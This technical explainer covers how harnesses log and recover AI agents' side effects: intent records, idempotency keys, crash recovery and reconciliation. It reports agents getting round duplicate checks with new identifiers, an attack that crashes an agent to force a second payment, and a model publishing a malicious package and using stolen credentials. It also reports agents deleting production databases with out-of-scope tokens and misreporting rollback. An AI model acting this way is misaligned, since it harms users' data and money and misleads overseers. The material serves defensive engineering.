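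Databases have worked this way for decades, using write-ahead logging. Before writing changed data to disk, a database describes the change in its log and makes sure the description has reached storage that keeps its contents through a crash. The best-known method, ARIES, comes from a 1992 paper by C. Mohan and colleagues. After a crash, ARIES goes through the log to find the transactions that were under way, repeats logged changes that hadn't reached the disk, and then undoes the changes of unfinished transactions. Every page of data contains the number of the last log entry that changed it, so the database can tell which changes are already there.

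*SAFEFLOW* (2025) was an early attempt to adapt this method to agents. Recording each operation before starting it works well for agents, because the harness can find out after a crash which operations were under way. Repeating and undoing operations works poorly. The harness can't inspect the payment service's disk to see whether the refund is there, so repeating the request may pay the customer twice. It also can't undo an e-mail that someone has read. *LogAct* (2026) gives a more general reason: a database logs structured transactions that it can repeat and undo, whereas an agent may run any code.

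### Intent first, outcome afterwards

An intent record states what the harness is about to do. An outcome record states what happened and points back to the intent. For a refund, the harness would:

1. Wait until approvals and hooks have finished, so that the arguments are final.
2. Save the intent record, with the exact arguments, the target, the expected effect and an idempotency key.
3. Wait for confirmation that the record is durable.
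4. Send the request, together with the key.
5. Save the outcome record.

The two records for the 40-dollar refund could look like this:

```json
{
  "record": "intent",
  "intent_id": "int_2087",
  "run_id": "run_5512",
  "call_id": "call_7Qm2",
  "tool": { "name": "refund_payment", "version": "2.4.1" },
  "target": "payments-live",
  "arguments": { "order": "A-1042", "amount": 40, "currency": "USD" },
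  "expected_effect": { "refunded_before": 0, "refunded_after": 40 },
  "idempotency_key": "refund/C-881",
  "saved_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.205Z"
}
{
  "record": "outcome",
  "intent_id": "int_2087",
  "status": "accepted",
  "result_returned": { "refund": "re_3391", "state": "pending" },
  "ended_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:09.012Z"
}
```

An idempotency key lets a service recognise a repeated request. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. If the key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of making a second payment. The simulated billing service in Li's experiments follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it also rejects a known key that arrives with different arguments.

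The expected effect includes the total before the refund, because nobody could check "adds 40 dollars" later without knowing that total. The arguments are equally important, because the harness may need them to resend the same request after a crash.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make a record durable. Handing it to the operating system is enough if only the harness crashes. Forcing it onto the storage device takes longer but also protects it from a power cut. Joshi's own harness only hands records to the operating system. For refunds, the shop should force the record onto the storage device, or save it on another machine and wait for that machine's reply.

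The 8.3 milliseconds that Nian and colleagues measured for Aegis suggest that the delay is small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The effect on throughput can be larger. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested an agent runtime that keeps intent records. The full version completed 42 operations per second on a Linux machine, compared with 319 for a version without durable records. The full version also sealed its evidence against tampering, so intent records account for only part of the difference. If 100,000 of the shop's million daily calls change something, the average is just over one per second, well below even the slower rate.

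A single intent record isn't enough for a program that performs several operations. The evening script `close_day.py` pays three refunds, but an intent record for the shell command would list none of them. If the script crashed after the second refund, the log wouldn't show how many it had paid. The software that sends requests to the payment service, such as the broker that adds the account's key, should therefore write an intent record before each refund. The shop should make the script send its refunds through that software too.

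### When the log is unavailable

If the harness can't save the intent record, it has to choose between blocking the call and going ahead without a record.

Blocking a refund usually does little harm, because the customer only waits longer for the money. Issuing it without a record could leave a refund that nobody can later connect to a request. It would also give a thief a reason to attack the log first, since every refund after that would go unrecorded.

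A strict rule against acting without a record lets one broken database stop every agent in the company. Some delays also do more harm than a missing entry. For example, an agent that disables a stolen payment key shouldn't wait for the log to recover. If the rule stops ordinary work too often, employees may switch it off.

When the harness can't write the record, blocking the call seems the better default for irreversible operations, with exceptions for a short list of emergency tools. For those, the harness can record the intended call on a local disk and copy it to the main log later. The operator should choose whether to block for each tool in advance. Otherwise, the outcome will depend on how the code happens to handle a failed write.

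Failing to save the outcome record is different because the refund has already gone out. Xu's runtime doesn't mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Withholding the "complete" status keeps the log accurate but can't prevent the side effect. The harness should keep trying to save the outcome and hold any further irreversible calls in the same run until the save succeeds.

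### Four crashes during one refund

Suppose the harness crashes at one of four points during the refund:

| Moment of the crash | In the log | At the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness saves the intent | Nothing | No refund |
| After it saves the intent, before it sends the request | Intent only | No refund |
| After it sends the request, before the reply arrives | Intent only | A refund, no refund, or a request still on its way |
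| After the reply arrives, before it saves the outcome | Intent only | A refund or a refusal |

After the first crash, the harness can safely start again. The other three crashes all leave the same log, which records an intent but no outcome, whether or not the customer has the money.

Adding an entry such as "sending now" wouldn't solve this, because the harness could crash between writing that entry and sending the request. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness that logs every effect before it happens, acknowledges the same gap. Changing the outside world and recording the result remain separate operations, and the harness can always crash between them.

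After such a crash, Joshi's harness gives the model a substitute result: "outcome unknown, check before repeating". That wording is right for the last three rows, but the harness also uses it after a crash for calls that never started, which Joshi lists as an open problem. Some other harnesses that Joshi tested accept no new messages until a person has dealt with the unknown outcome.

The payment service's records can settle the matter. When the harness restarts, it looks for every intent without an outcome and asks the service for a refund with that key:

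1. If the service finds one, the harness saves the missing outcome record, marked as recovered, with the time of the check.
2. If the service finds none, the harness sends the saved request again with the same key.
3. If the service doesn't answer, the status stays "unknown", and the harness tries again later or alerts someone.

The second step is safe even if the original request is still on its way, because both requests have the same key and the service acts only on the first to arrive. The query is still needed because services keep keys only for a limited time. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), for example, recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If the harness crashed on a Friday and resent the request on Monday without querying first, such a service would pay the refund again. The shop can also put the key in the refund's reference field, if the service has one,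 so that the query works for longer.

Xu's experiment shows why the query is needed as well as the key. Across 200 crashes and repeated requests, the full runtime never repeated an effect, while three simpler versions without intent records each repeated effects 117 times. When Xu switched off only the query, the runtime still repeated no effects, but after each of the 100 crashes between an effect and its record, it couldn't tell whether the action had happened. Xu built both the runtime and the system it acted on, and reused 24 invented cases throughout, so the figures show that the method works but don't measure how often live systems would need it.

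Some changes are safe to repeat without a key. One operation in Xu's tests moved a case from one state to another only if the case was still in the expected state. In later tests where replies were lost or late, the simpler versions also sent this request twice, and the target always rejected the second. The shop could update its customer notes the same way, by having the database change a note only if the old text is still there.

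### Why checking is not enough without a key

Suppose the payment service didn't accept keys but let the shop list its refunds. Li proves that the harness can't always handle a timeout correctly by looking for the refund and requesting it again only if it finds none.

A refund request can time out because the network lost it or because it is delayed and will arrive after a time *δ*. The two cases look identical at first. New refunds appear in the list with a lag of *λ*. A harness that always completes the refund when the request was lost has to send a second request within some time *T* of the timeout. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the list looks the same in both cases until then, so the harness also sends a second request when the first was only delayed, and the customer gets two refunds.

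Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. When every late request in Li's sandbox arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99 percent of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84 percent of runs, and an average run took 50 simulated minutes.

Keys worked much better. When Li made every write in the simulated services accept a key and changed nothing else, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The agents attached keys in 98 percent of runs without being told to.

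### An e-mail service with no way to check

The harness can crash at the same four points when it sends the confirmation e-mail, but suppose the shop's mail company accepts no idempotency keys and offers no list of sent messages. If the harness then finds an intent record for the e-mail with no outcome, it cannot check whether the e-mail was sent.

Whether the harness should then resend the e-mail depends on whether a duplicate or a missing e-mail would do more harm. A shop might resend a refund confirmation, since a duplicate is only a small nuisance. But a duplicate order to a supplier could bring a second delivery, so someone should phone the supplier first. The operator can set this choice for each tool. If the harness resends the e-mail, it should save a new intent that refers to the old one and leave the first outcome as "unknown", because a successful second attempt doesn't show whether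 the first one succeeded.

The shop can make this case rarer by choosing a mail company that accepts keys or reports deliveries. It could also put each message in an outgoing queue in its own database and allow only one message per key, so that an agent can't queue the same message twice. But the program that empties the queue can still crash after handing a message to the mail company and before recording that it did.

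Agents can be more careful when they have nothing to check. Li's sandbox includes a social network where nobody can look up earlier posts. After a fault there, the stronger models asked a simulated human operator for help in 87 percent of runs and duplicated the post in 13 percent. When they could check a list that updated late, they trusted it and produced duplicates in 31 percent of runs. The comparison makes asking for help look more effective than it would be in a real shop, because the simulated operator always knew what had happened and an employee wouldn't always know.

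However, agents weren't more careful with irreversible calls. After an unclear fault, they repeated an e-mail or comment without checking in 9.6 percent of runs, and a reversible change in 6.3 percent. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to leave the decision to the model.

### When the agent plans again after a restart

Keys protect the shop only if the second request has the same key as the first. An ordinary program that restarts will usually repeat its request exactly, but a language model writes the request again and may word it differently.

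*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The model makes up a random reference number, which the bank uses to detect duplicates. After the transfer, the agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply from that service crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the transfer. The model no longer has any record of the payment, so it makes up a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another 500 dollars. In a simulation of this set-up, the bank paid Bob twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

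Setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words, doesn't reliably prevent this. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

Other experiments have found the same weakness without an attacker. Li's agents nearly always reused their keys. They repeated 432 delayed requests under the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both requests produced duplicates. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites a paper called Rubicon, in which agents used a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries. In a small test of their own, Trofimov and Novikov gave a model's earlier calls fixed identifiers and rejected repeats that reused an identifier with different arguments. Three of the rejected calls repeated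 work the model had already done, and each time the model got round the rejection by choosing a new identifier.

Trofimov and Novikov also studied failures that had not been planted, using recordings from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing short programs. A program may fail after making some of its changes, and the agent then rewrites it. In a sample of 143 confirmed cases, 30 recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated a change. The others deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. An idempotency key would not have prevented the new mistakes. Almost all the confirmed cases involved one shopping app, and more than half came from one model, so the rate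 may not apply elsewhere.

A model's decision to retry can depend on irrelevant details. *RetryBench* (2026) found that two OpenAI models retried less often when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions, mainly on two of the benchmark's four tasks. It recommends reporting separately whether a model was allowed to retry, what effects it caused and whether it completed the recovery.

### Binding the key to the intended refund

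The harness should therefore choose the key itself and replace any the model supplies. It could compute the key from the call's contents, as *Agent-First Tool API* does with selected fields. If the key came from the order number and the amount, a repeated refund of 40 dollars would have the same key even if the model worded the rest of the call differently.

This works for exact repeats but can block legitimate calls. If two items in the order cost 40 dollars each and both arrived broken, the second refund would look like a repeat of the first. Trofimov and Novikov found that such keys would have matched 100 to 118 of the 132 harmful changes in their recordings, depending on how strictly the keys compared arguments. The keys would also have matched at least 250 changes that the tasks required. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart had to put the same product back in.

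A better key is based on the reason for the refund. Suppose the shop's complaints system gives each broken item its own number, and this one is C-881. The harness builds the key `refund/C-881` from the complaint that started the run. If the agent restarts and plans the refund again, the complaint number and the key stay the same. A second broken item has its own complaint number and therefore its own key. If the shop owes another refund for the same complaint, an employee can add a suffix to the key and record why.

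The new plan may also change the amount. If the agent now proposes 45 dollars for complaint C-881, a service that follows Stripe's rules will reject the request because it reuses a key with a different amount. The harness should catch this earlier by searching its intents for the key before it sends anything. It can then settle the first refund and ask a person whether the customer is due another 5 dollars.

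Zheng and colleagues propose a similar check called "replay or fork". After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the logged one. If the calls mean the same thing, the harness returns the stored result without running the tool. If they differ in something important, such as the recipient, the harness blocks the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. The system hasn't been built, and the second model could misjudge a call, so a fixed rule based on the complaint number seems safer for refunds.

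The harness can also avoid the new plan by settling any open intent it finds after a restart, using the saved arguments and key, before it returns control to the model. The model then receives the result of the original refund and does not need to request another.

### Checkpoints and durable execution

Many agent frameworks can resume an interrupted run from a checkpoint, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a checkpoint restores the agent's state and leaves the payment service's state unchanged. Zheng and colleagues examined 12 of these frameworks and found reports of repeated or stale side effects in every one.

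*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an invoice payment in LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents out of connected steps. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after a whole step has finished, and one step contained both the payment and the check of its receipt. When the run failed during the receipt check, LangGraph went back to the checkpoint where the payment was approved but not yet made, and paid the invoice again under the same approval. The payment had no stable key to identify the second attempt as a repeat. Putting the payment in its own step would shorten the period in which a crash could lead to a second payment, but a crash could still come just after the payment, before the checkpoint was saved.

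Whether resuming a run repeats a tool call varies between frameworks and even within one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested two frameworks with real models. After OpenAI's Agents SDK restored a saved session, the agent did not repeat its charge. LangGraph ignored a stray attempt to resume one run, but in another test, a second resume with an edited decision ran the tool again with the old value. Anyone who relies on resuming should test it with the versions they use.

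Restoring an old state can also bring back a used approval. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent deleted one customer's data with a manager's single-use approval. After a rewind, the agent had the approval again and tried to use it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals. Intents and used approvals should therefore be stored outside the state that a framework can restore, so that a rewind doesn't erase them.

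Durable-execution systems, such as Temporal and Restate, go further than checkpoints. They save the result of each step that could turn out differently on a rerun, and after a crash they rerun the program with the saved results. If the harness treats each model reply as such a step, the model doesn't plan the refund a second time. *LogAct* notes that these systems assume the order of steps is fixed in advance, whereas an agent decides as it goes. They also need idempotency keys, because the system may crash after the payment service has acted but before it saves the result.

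If the agent rewrites its program after an error, the saved results may no longer fit the new version. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) compares each state-changing call in the new version with the completed calls from the old one and returns the stored result when they match. If the new version would alter the arguments or order of a completed call, the software stops reusing results and goes through the calls one at a time.

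### Compensating for completed steps

When an operation has gone through and turns out to be wrong, the shop may be able to make up for it. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas, in which a long task consists of small transactions, each paired with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For the refund run, they might be:

| Completed step | Compensating action | What remains |
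|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 dollars | Cancel the refund within the hour | The refund and the cancellation in the payment service's records |
| Add a note to the customer record | Restore the old text | An entry in the database's history, if it keeps one |
| Send the confirmation | Send a correction | Two e-mails that the customer may have read |

None of these restores the earlier state exactly, so the log should keep the original outcome and add the compensation as a new operation that refers to it. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, which is also a sensible rule for an audit.

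A compensating action changes something, so it needs its own intent record and key. The harness also has to determine any unknown outcome before compensating. If the shop charged a customer 40 dollars to correct a suspected double refund, and the second refund had never happened, the customer would be 40 dollars short. Trofimov and Novikov recorded agents doing damage while cleaning up, including three recoveries that emptied a shopping cart that existed before the run.

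GoEX, a 2024 design by Patil and colleagues, was an early attempt to let people undo actions taken by language models. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its effect than to approve it beforehand. GoEX therefore lets a person undo the action, which works better for files and database entries than for e-mails, and limits the possible damage from actions that can't be undone.

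Later systems differ in how they determine the compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a model write them when it plans the task, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to find the compensating call and its arguments, because a model can get both wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes writing the compensation into the policy that permits the action. It also warns that undoing one agent's work becomes hard once other agents have acted on it.

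For the shop, a fixed table like the one above is safer than asking a model to invent an undo during a failure. Few designs offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Holding effects back

Another way to limit the damage is to delay irreversible steps until everything else has succeeded. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole sequence of agent steps as one transaction, and rolls back or compensates for its effects if it fails a check. *Cordon* (2026) separates changes that the system can roll back from external effects such as e-mails, which it holds in a waiting area. It allows a transaction *T* to commit, meaning to become final, only under three conditions:

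commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

Before Cordon commits a transaction, the transaction must satisfy the current constraints *C* (the user's intent, the agent's authority and the rules). All external effects *E* must still be pending, and the system must be able to restore the local state, *W* and *D*. After the commit, Cordon releases each external effect with an idempotency key. Once an effect is released, the system can only record it and compensate for it.

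*Atomix* (2026) applies a similar idea when several agents work on the same resources. It gives each effect a key, a class and, where possible, a way to compensate for it. It lets a transaction take effect only when no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive.

In the refund run, the harness could hold the confirmation e-mail until it has saved a successful outcome for the refund. Customers would then never get confirmation of a failed refund. Sending the e-mail is still an irreversible call with the same four crash points, so it needs an intent record too.

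The harness can hold back an effect only if the agent can continue without its result. The agent doesn't use a result from the e-mail, so the harness can send it last. It can't hold back the refund in the same way if the confirmation has to include the refund number, because the payment service issues that number only when it accepts the refund.

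## Recording what changed in files, accounts and remote systems

An outcome record contains a service's response to a request. If a payment service reports that it has refunded 40 dollars, the harness can save that response exactly, but the response doesn't prove that the customer has the money. Verifying a tool's reported effect requires checking the system that the agent changed.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) divides a correct run into two parts, using terms from the theory of program specifications. The postcondition is that the requested change happened, for example that an order now has a $40 refund. The frame condition is that nothing else changed, so there is no second refund and no change to another customer's order. A success message is only weak evidence that the requested change happened, and it provides no evidence that everything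 else stayed the same.

### Three ways to check an effect

The harness can read the affected system's state just before and just after the call, or collect the entries the system wrote in its own change log. A separate program can also read the state later, using a different route from the one the agent used.

Comparing the state before and after an agent acts shows the net difference but not who caused it, and it misses any change reversed in between. A change log lists each change, usually with the time and the account responsible, but anyone relying on it has to trust whoever runs the system. Checking the state again later can reveal a refund that failed after the agent had finished, but it doesn't show how or when the refund failed.

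The later read has to be independent of the tool it is checking. Suppose the shop's order tool keeps recent orders in memory. Reading an order again through the same tool may return the stored copy, so the check would miss any mistake in that copy. A program with its own read-only account could query the database directly. It should wait long enough for changes to appear, since some services update their lists late.

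### Files

| Method | What it saves | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The whole folder at one moment | Little space if the storage system shares unchanged data between snapshots, otherwise a full copy | Who made a change |
| Diff | The lines that differ between two versions | Very little space, but the harness needs the old version to compute it | Anything readable about images and compressed files |
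| Hashes | A fingerprint of each file | About 1 MB for 10,000 files, plus the time to read them all | What the change was |

The evening script `close_day.py` empties the list of pending returns. A snapshot of that list from just before the script ran would have shown which three refunds were due.

Hashing a 2 GB folder takes about four seconds if the disk delivers 500 MB per second, and the harness has to do it twice for each call. Software can save time by skipping files whose size and modification date haven't changed. But a program can set a file's modification date to any value, so this shortcut is unsafe if the agent might hide a change.

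All these methods miss files that a command creates and deletes between the two readings, as well as anything outside the watched folder. Hagar's TRACE, which records file changes in a fresh workspace for each run, also misses changes outside that workspace. Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, leaves out untracked files that a project tells it to ignore, which often include configuration files containing passwords.

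### Databases

The method with the least overhead is to give each row a version number that rises by one with every change. If the customer record was at version 7 before the agent added its note and is at version 8 afterwards, it changed exactly once. If it is at version 9, somebody else changed the record too, or the agent changed it twice. The number doesn't show what changed, and deleting the row also deletes the number.

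A trigger is code that the database runs whenever a row changes. It can copy the old and new values into a history table as part of the same transaction, so the change can't go through without its history entry. Triggers record changes from every program that uses the database, but they slow down each write, and an administrator can switch them off. In PostgreSQL, the TRUNCATE command also empties a whole table without running the triggers for individual rows, so an agent could delete every customer record without adding anything to the history table.

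Change data capture software reads the database's write-ahead log and turns it into a stream of changes. It adds little work to each write and can send the stream to another machine immediately. By default, PostgreSQL identifies a changed or deleted row by its key and omits most of its old values, so an operator who needs those values has to enable them in advance. The stream also omits commands that alter the structure of the database, such as deleting an entire table.

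Neither method links a change to a tool call by itself. The harness can add this link by writing the call ID into the row in the same transaction as the change. The history should also be stored outside the database, because a history table is lost if its database is lost.

### Cloud and web services

The shop can't install triggers in another company's system, so it depends on the details that the service provides:

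| Detail | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resource ID | Identifies the object that the call changed | Doesn't show what the object is for |
| Version number | Shows whether the object changed again later | Some services don't provide one |
| Request ID | Finds this one request in the provider's records | Arrives with the reply, so a timeout loses it |
| Provider's audit log | Gives the account, the time and the operation | May arrive minutes later, and often leaves out stored files by default |

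Saving these details takes only a few bytes per call. Request IDs often come in the reply's headers, which many tools discard, so the developer may have to change the tool to keep them. If the service accepts an identifier from the client, the harness should send one, because it will still have that identifier after a timeout. Resource IDs are more reliable than names, since someone can delete a storage folder and create another with the same name.

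### Messages and payments

An email service's first response usually means only that it has accepted the message for sending. It may later report that the recipient's mail server accepted or rejected it. A delivered message can still land in a spam folder, and a delivery receipt doesn't prove that anyone read it.

Refunds also take time to settle. The payment service may first report a refund as pending, then send a notice days later that it failed because the customer had closed the account. The program that follows up background jobs can receive these notices and match them to the original call by refund number or message ID. Notices can get lost, so the program should also check the status of any refund that stays pending for more than a few days.

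### One refund in the agent's log, two at the payment service

The shop can now settle the double refund. Its log for order A-1042 contains one intent and one outcome, with the refund number re_3391 and the request ID req_81c4. The total refunded was 0 before the call and 40 dollars after it. When the customer complains, the investigator asks the payment service for every refund on the order:

| Refund | Time on 5 October | Amount | Request ID | Idempotency key | Requested by |
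|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| re_3391 | 09:14:08 | 40 | req_81c4 | refund/C-881 | The agent's account |
| re_3406 | 10:02:51 | 40 | req_a97e | None | An employee's account |

The first request ID matches the agent's log. The second is not in that log, and the payment service attributes the request to an employee, who refunded the customer by hand. Several explanations fit the chat transcript, but only this one also fits the payment service's entries. If the second refund had come from the agent's account within a few seconds of the first, the investigator would have suspected a network library or a duplicate delivery instead.

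The harness correctly read 40 dollars after the call, but it did so 48 minutes before the employee's refund, so the comparison could not have caught the duplicate. The idempotency key didn't help either, because the employee's request had no key.

The shop doesn't have to wait for a complaint. A program can reconcile the two sets of records every night:

1. Collect both lists for the same period, with a margin at each end for clocks that disagree.
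2. Match entries by refund number, and by request ID or idempotency key where the refund number is missing.
3. Let each log entry match only one refund.
4. Compare the amount, currency and final state of each pair.
5. Give the unmatched entries to a person.

Suppose the agents' logs contain 412 refunds for one day and the payment service has 415. The totals differ by only three, but the program might match 409 pairs and leave nine refunds to explain, with three appearing only in the logs and six only at the payment service. An entry found only in the logs may be a refund that never happened, and one found only at the service may come from an employee, a retry or an unlogged tool.

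The third step is easy to forget. A program that looked up each refund by order number would find the agent's single entry twice and report no problem with either refund. Matching by amount and time is less reliable than matching by identifier, because two customers may each receive 40 dollars within the same minute.

### Changes that other people make at the same time

If the employee had made the refund at 09:14:08, while the agent's request was running, the total would have been 0 before the call and 80 after it. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would think the agent had made both refunds.

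The risk depends on how busy the data are. If other people's changes arrive independently at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one during a window of length *w* is

1 − e^(−*rw*).

For a stock table that changes 360 times an hour, a two-second window gives *rw* = 0.2 and an 18 percent chance. For a single order that changes once a day, the chance with the same window is about 0.002 percent.

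To confirm the refund, the harness should therefore compare only the order, not the whole table. But this comparison can't test the frame condition, since the agent might also have altered a different order. The change log avoids this trade-off if the agent has its own database account and the log records which account made each change. The shop can then list everything that account changed, in any table, and leave out everyone else's changes.

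### A file write that starts a deployment

Some tool calls have effects that occur later, in other systems. Suppose the shop's agent corrects a delivery price in one of the website's files. The tool returns "file saved", and a diff shows one changed line. Saving the file also starts an automatic deployment, which puts a new version of the website online four minutes later. The new version then sends the price to a comparison site.

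| Step | Where the evidence is | Link to the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the file | Harness log | Call ID |
| The code repository stores the change | Repository history | The call ID, if the harness adds it to the description of the change |
| The deployment system publishes the website | Deployment log | The repository's identifier for the change |
| The comparison site receives the price | The other company's log | A deployment number, if the shop sends one |

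A reading taken right after the call would find only the first effect. The shop needs a list of the files, tables and folders whose changes set off other programs. The harness can then label such a write by its most serious consequence and schedule a second reading for when the deployment should have finished. Linking the effects depends on each system passing an identifier to the next. If a system drops it, the investigator has to match them by timing, which becomes unreliable when two deployments run close together.

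### A package that ran on 15 other systems

The shop can trace the price to the comparison site because it knows where its website sends data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an effect that spread to machines neither the model nor its operator had chosen. Anthropic had wrongly told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access during a hacking test. The model found instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist. After mistakenly concluding that PyPI, the public registry for Python software, was part of the simulation, it published a malicious package there under that name.

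The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package's hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used those credentials to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

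An operator's harness can record the upload, the registry's reply and whatever later comes back to the agent. Before-and-after readings of the test environment wouldn't include the 15 systems. The registry may count downloads, but a download doesn't prove that anyone ran the code. Finding out what the code did on each machine would require records from that machine's owner.

Those owners may not have noticed anything. Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. When it first sent out notices, it could reach two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. For a call that publishes something, the log should therefore contain the exact file or its hash, its name and version, and the times when it became public and stopped being available, so that other companies can search their own systems for it.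 Anthropic gave PyPI's staff technical details of this kind.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and hadn't realised that the test version and the live version of the app shared one database.

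The agent admitted the deletion but told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He would have lost the data permanently if he had relied on the agent's account, which was right about the deletion but wrong about the rollback.

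Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which supports the second explanation. Either way, the answer needed testing, for instance by restoring a copy into a separate database.

The agent had also invented data, including a database of 4,000 people who didn't exist. Counting rows before and after each call would have revealed the deletion, but a table of invented records can still have a normal row count. To detect those records, the shop would need to compare some of the table's contents with an earlier copy.

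Most of this comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, and The Stack quotes him saying the company had backups. None of these accounts includes the database log, so they don't establish which commands the agent ran or in what order.

### PocketOS and its missing backups

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the provider published the request that deleted the data. The customer, PocketOS, makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error while working on a test version of the system. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the live database at Railway,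 the company's hosting provider.

The request contained only a command and a volume ID, and the ID doesn't show whether the volume belongs to the test system or the live one. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the test system would be affected and hadn't checked whether both systems shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the harness could have established which systems used the volume by looking it up before the call and saving the result.

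Crane then believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, as described in Railway's documentation, and restored a three-month-old copy. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, but that Railway also kept copies elsewhere for disaster recovery. Railway recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. A dashboard can show a system's state incorrectly, so the log should record the source of each reading.

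Before that, Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails, which survived because other companies held them. Restoring the old backup also created mismatches between systems. Recent customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company still had them on record and continued to bill them.

Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on how it was made. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while a deletion through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

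### How benchmarks check the final state

Benchmarks for agents can test effects more thoroughly than a live business can, because their designers control the whole simulated environment. Nag and colleagues, for example, save each change in the environment's state as part of the agent's trace.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulate customers of a shop and an airline who ask an agent for returns, bookings and similar services. They write the user's instructions so that only one final database is correct, then compute a reward

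*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output,

where *r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and *r*_output is 1 if the agent told the user the required facts. A second refund that added an entry anywhere in that database would reduce the reward to zero. The test can still pass a bad run. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent might issue a return without the confirmation that the shop's policy requires, and the database would look the same.

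They also measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimated chance that *k* attempts all succeed is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over the tasks, where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 75 percent but a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21 percent. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61 percent on the shop's tasks and a pass^8 of about 25 percent.

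Scores are much higher now on the successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated user also has tools:

| Tasks | Best listed score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* |
| Shop | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* |
| Telecom support | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* |

OpenRouter uses one representative run per model, so its figure is little evidence of consistency. LLM Stats lists no independently verified result for either set of tasks, and all 30 of its telecom scores are self-reported.

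Other benchmarks check selected changes instead of the whole state. *AndroidWorld* (2024) tests agents on phone apps and checks whether the expected database rows were added or deleted. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, runs tests on the changes in its databases. Abrich examined how well such tests enforce the frame condition by taking correct runs, adding one error to each and regrading them.

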